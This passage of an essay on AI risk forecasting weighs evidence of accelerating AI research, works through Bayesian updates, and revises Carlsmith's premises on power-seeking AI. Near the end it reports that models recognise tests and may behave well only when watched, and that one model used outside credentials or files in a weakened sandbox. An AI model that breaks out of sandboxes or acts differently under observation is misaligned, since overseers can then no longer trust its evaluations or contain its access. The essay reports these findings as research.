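Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sets out the evidence that the threshold has been crossed. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase. Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. It is easy to extend these claims to APS systems, although none of them is about such systems. Carlsmith requires AI to be capable at only "some set of tasks", and he deliberately included systems that might not be very threatening.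 If hacking or AI research alone is enough, and if the premise is about what a company could build instead of what it has released, then the threshold has probably been crossed.

The strongest argument against this is that doubling the speed of research doesn't "fully automate" it if people still choose its direction, since an extremely good tool would do the same. In Wiblin's July interview, Ord said that AI research involves deciding which experiments to run, spotting important conceptual problems and inventing new architectures, and that AI had not demonstrated these abilities. Jaffe and Sherburn's results have since weakened the point about experiments, but not the other two. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models did badly on METR's open-ended tasks in November.

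The speed-up may also have a cause other than AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Anthropic's speed-up could have come from the same change in training methods, adopted later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, since it finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models. METR itself acknowledges that much of the evidence it saw has several plausible interpretations.

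The other argument against is that much power comes from persuasion and from business or political strategy, where there is far less evidence that AI outperforms the best people. Ord compares even a superintelligence in a data centre to an exceptionally bright graduate, who would still lack experience, relationships and other people's trust. He thinks reaching senior level could take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job.

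So the answer depends on how much the definition requires. The credences below are rough judgements of how likely it is that a leading company could already build such a system within a year of deciding to.

| Reading of "advanced capability" | Credence that it is already buildable |
|---|---|
| Most of the technical work in one field, such as hacking | 90% |
| Nearly all the work in one field, including the choice of goals | 60% |
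| Nearly all the work in two fields | 40% |

The last row is the version of the question written out earlier, in which a panel would decide, and on that reading the question is still open. This reading is the most defensible because a system that excels in one field but needs people in all the others is unlikely to threaten anyone's control.

### The fall in pretraining loss

The most striking recent evidence about the speed of progress comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that tracking this loss is essential to understanding AI progress, and published OpenAI's record of it back to GPT-3.5.

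In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it, would have suggested a slowdown.

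This doesn't show that AI is improving seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the models became far more capable. Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, which does not affect loss, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Since loss did not reflect most of the progress from 2023 to 2025, it may exaggerate progress in 2026.

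The change also has a possible mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Loss would then fall suddenly before returning to a slower decline. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which is possible because the sample of text is small. Two broader indices of capability show no break at that point. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch between loss and capability measures, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

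### Updating in odds form

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence like this should move an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a sceptical forecaster, before seeing the loss data, gave a 40% chance that, on the strict reading, people will be able to build APS systems by the end of 2030. The prior odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. The forecaster thinks a real acceleration in pretraining had a 20% chance of appearing by now if the claim is true, and a 5% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.05, or 4, so the odds rise to 2.67 and the probability to 73%.

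But this leaves out gw's explanation. If there was also a 10% chance that OpenAI would catch up after a slump and produce the same curve, whether or not the claim is true, the two probabilities become

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28 and 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

The ratio is now only 1.9, and the probability rises to 56%. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. How surprising or impressive the evidence is doesn't matter by itself. A rival explanation that works equally well whether the claim is true or false moves the ratio closer to 1.

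A forecaster can check a ratio by asking what the opposite result would have meant. With these numbers, an unbroken trend would have had a ratio of 0.72/0.855, or 0.84, and would have lowered the 40% estimate to 36%. A forecaster who would have treated an unbroken trend as uninformative cannot justify a large update now. It is best to write down both probabilities before the result comes out, because almost any result can seem expected afterwards.

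The forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when the claim is assumed true and when it is assumed false. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic and the break in OpenAI's loss came out within three weeks of each other and may largely reflect the same progress in the field. Using a ratio of 1.9 for each would raise the forecaster's probability from 40% to 71%. If the first result already made the second likely, the second ratio should be closer to 1 and the final probability closer to 56%.

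How much the evidence should change the estimate also depends on the claim's end date. Evidence about the speed of progress helps distinguish arrival in 2028 from arrival in 2045, but a premise about arrival by 2070 is true in either case. The same loss data might therefore have a likelihood ratio of 2 for a window ending in 2030 and 1.2 for one ending in 2070.

### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress over the last few years. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI achieved it in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks, and the superforecasters were further off on each.

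AI researchers' forecasts were no better for harder mathematics. Their median estimate in the December 2024 survey was that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054, but it did so 21 months after the survey. People who study AI progress full time have also been surprised. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

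This record is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because milestones that have already happened are a biased sample. Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 2030 for each of ten milestones, and one of them happens every year from 2026 to 2035. Those are good forecasts, since half of the milestones happen by 2030. But a reviewer at the end of 2027 sees only two results, both early, and concludes that the forecaster's dates are too late. A fair review uses questions with a fixed deadline and also counts the events that didn't happen. Such a review could include the Olympiad question but not the 2054 forecast, which people quote only because the event came early.

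We also can't correct the forecast for HLMI by the size of the error in a forecast for a single problem. The researchers expected the open problem to take about 29 years to solve, roughly 17 times too long. Those surveyed in October 2023 expected HLMI to take 24 years. Dividing that wait by 17 would have put HLMI in early 2025, but machines still cannot do every task better and more cheaply than people. The largest forecasting errors are in mathematics and on benchmarks, where a computer can check the answer, so they are weaker evidence about persuasion or political strategy.

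Very few forecasts that looked decades ahead have resolved, and a famous one overestimated progress instead of underestimating it. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The record is a good reason to give more probability to fast progress over the next five years, and to distrust anyone who puts that probability at 2%. But it gives almost no guidance on whether a probability for 2070 should be 80% or 95%.

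### When the premise is nearly certain

The table of readings implies a high credence for 2070. If APS systems aren't already buildable but have an 85% chance of becoming so by then, the strict reading gives 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.85, or 91%, and the loosest gives over 98%. The range taken from LEAP's AGI forecasts was lower, at 67% to 85%. But the panel answered in the spring, and the range depended on a 40% estimate for the chance of APS systems without AGI. The evidence from late 2026 is directly relevant to that estimate, and raising it to 80% increases the result of the earlier calculation from 75% to 89%.

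When the timelines credence is this high, the overall risk is almost the same as the conditional risk. With Carlsmith's later premises, raising the timelines credence from 91% to 98% increases the overall risk only from 7.2% to 7.7%. Soares's remaining hope was mostly that the systems would not arrive in time, so his overall risk rises from 77% to about 90% once they do.

Estimates for 2070 also stop being informative. Two forecasters can both give 95% for 2070 but 30% and 80% for 2030, and almost every practical decision depends on the 2030 estimates. An estimator can deal with this in two ways.

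- Shorten the window. Asking about the ends of 2028, 2030 and 2035 separates people who look identical at 2070. The end date for the catastrophe should stay later, for instance twenty years after arrival, or the shorter window will cut off most of the risk.
- Raise the capability threshold. This is the only choice that works if the threshold is already behind us, because the probability is then 100% for every end date. Carlsmith's own preference for a more precise threshold was machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, although he didn't think AI had to reach it to be dangerous. The "strategically superhuman" agents described earlier are another candidate.

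An estimator who changes the threshold must also change the conditional risk, as with the swap from APS systems to AGI, and must still count the risk from systems below the new threshold. Suppose the overall risk is 10%, and systems below the threshold account for one percentage point of it. If there is a 75% chance of reaching the threshold by 2070, the risk conditional on reaching it is 9/75, or 12%. The overall risk is still 10%, since 0.75 × 12% + 1% = 10%.

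It is also better not to round up to 100% too early, because infinite odds stay infinite whatever evidence arrives, and the estimator could never correct a mistake. Most of the remaining doubt is about what the words in the premise mean, and more benchmark results won't remove it. Once a panel or some other agreed method has settled the question, the estimator can drop the first premise and start the argument from the second.

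### The other premises need new values too

If the first row of Carlsmith's table is raised to 95% or 98%, the other five rows, which date from 2021, need updating too. Those five credences assumed that APS systems could arrive at any time up to 2070. If the systems come in the 2020s, the right figure is the risk given early arrival. People can also now observe much of what Carlsmith had to guess about incentives and behaviour.

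The estimate for incentives is the easiest to revise. Carlsmith gave 80% rather than a higher figure partly because useful AI might not have needed to plan or understand power. Companies now sell agents that plan, and OpenAI has published a target date for an automated researcher, so 98% seems closer.

The evidence on how hard it is to build safe systems is mixed. Models' ability to recognise tests counts towards strategic awareness, but it also makes it harder to tell a safe model from one that behaves well only when watched. It is therefore a reason to raise the estimate for the third premise as well as the first. But some measured behaviour has improved quickly. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting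 and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

On the loosest reading, APS systems have already existed for some months without a catastrophe, which is mildly reassuring. In the earlier example, the eventual risk from early arrival was 12.2%, and if a catastrophe was coming, it had a 10% chance of happening each year. One year without a catastrophe lowers the risk to 0.122 × 0.9/(1 − 0.122 × 0.1), or 11.1%.

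Suppose an estimator gives 97% for timelines and keeps the 2021 values for everything else. The total is 7.7%. If the estimator also gives 98% for incentives, 50% for the difficulty of building safe systems and 70% for high-impact damage, the total rises to 12.6%. Lowering the difficulty estimate to 25%, because building safe systems now seems easier, would halve that total to 6.3%. Raising the timelines estimate from 97% to 100% would change the total by less than half a percentage point.
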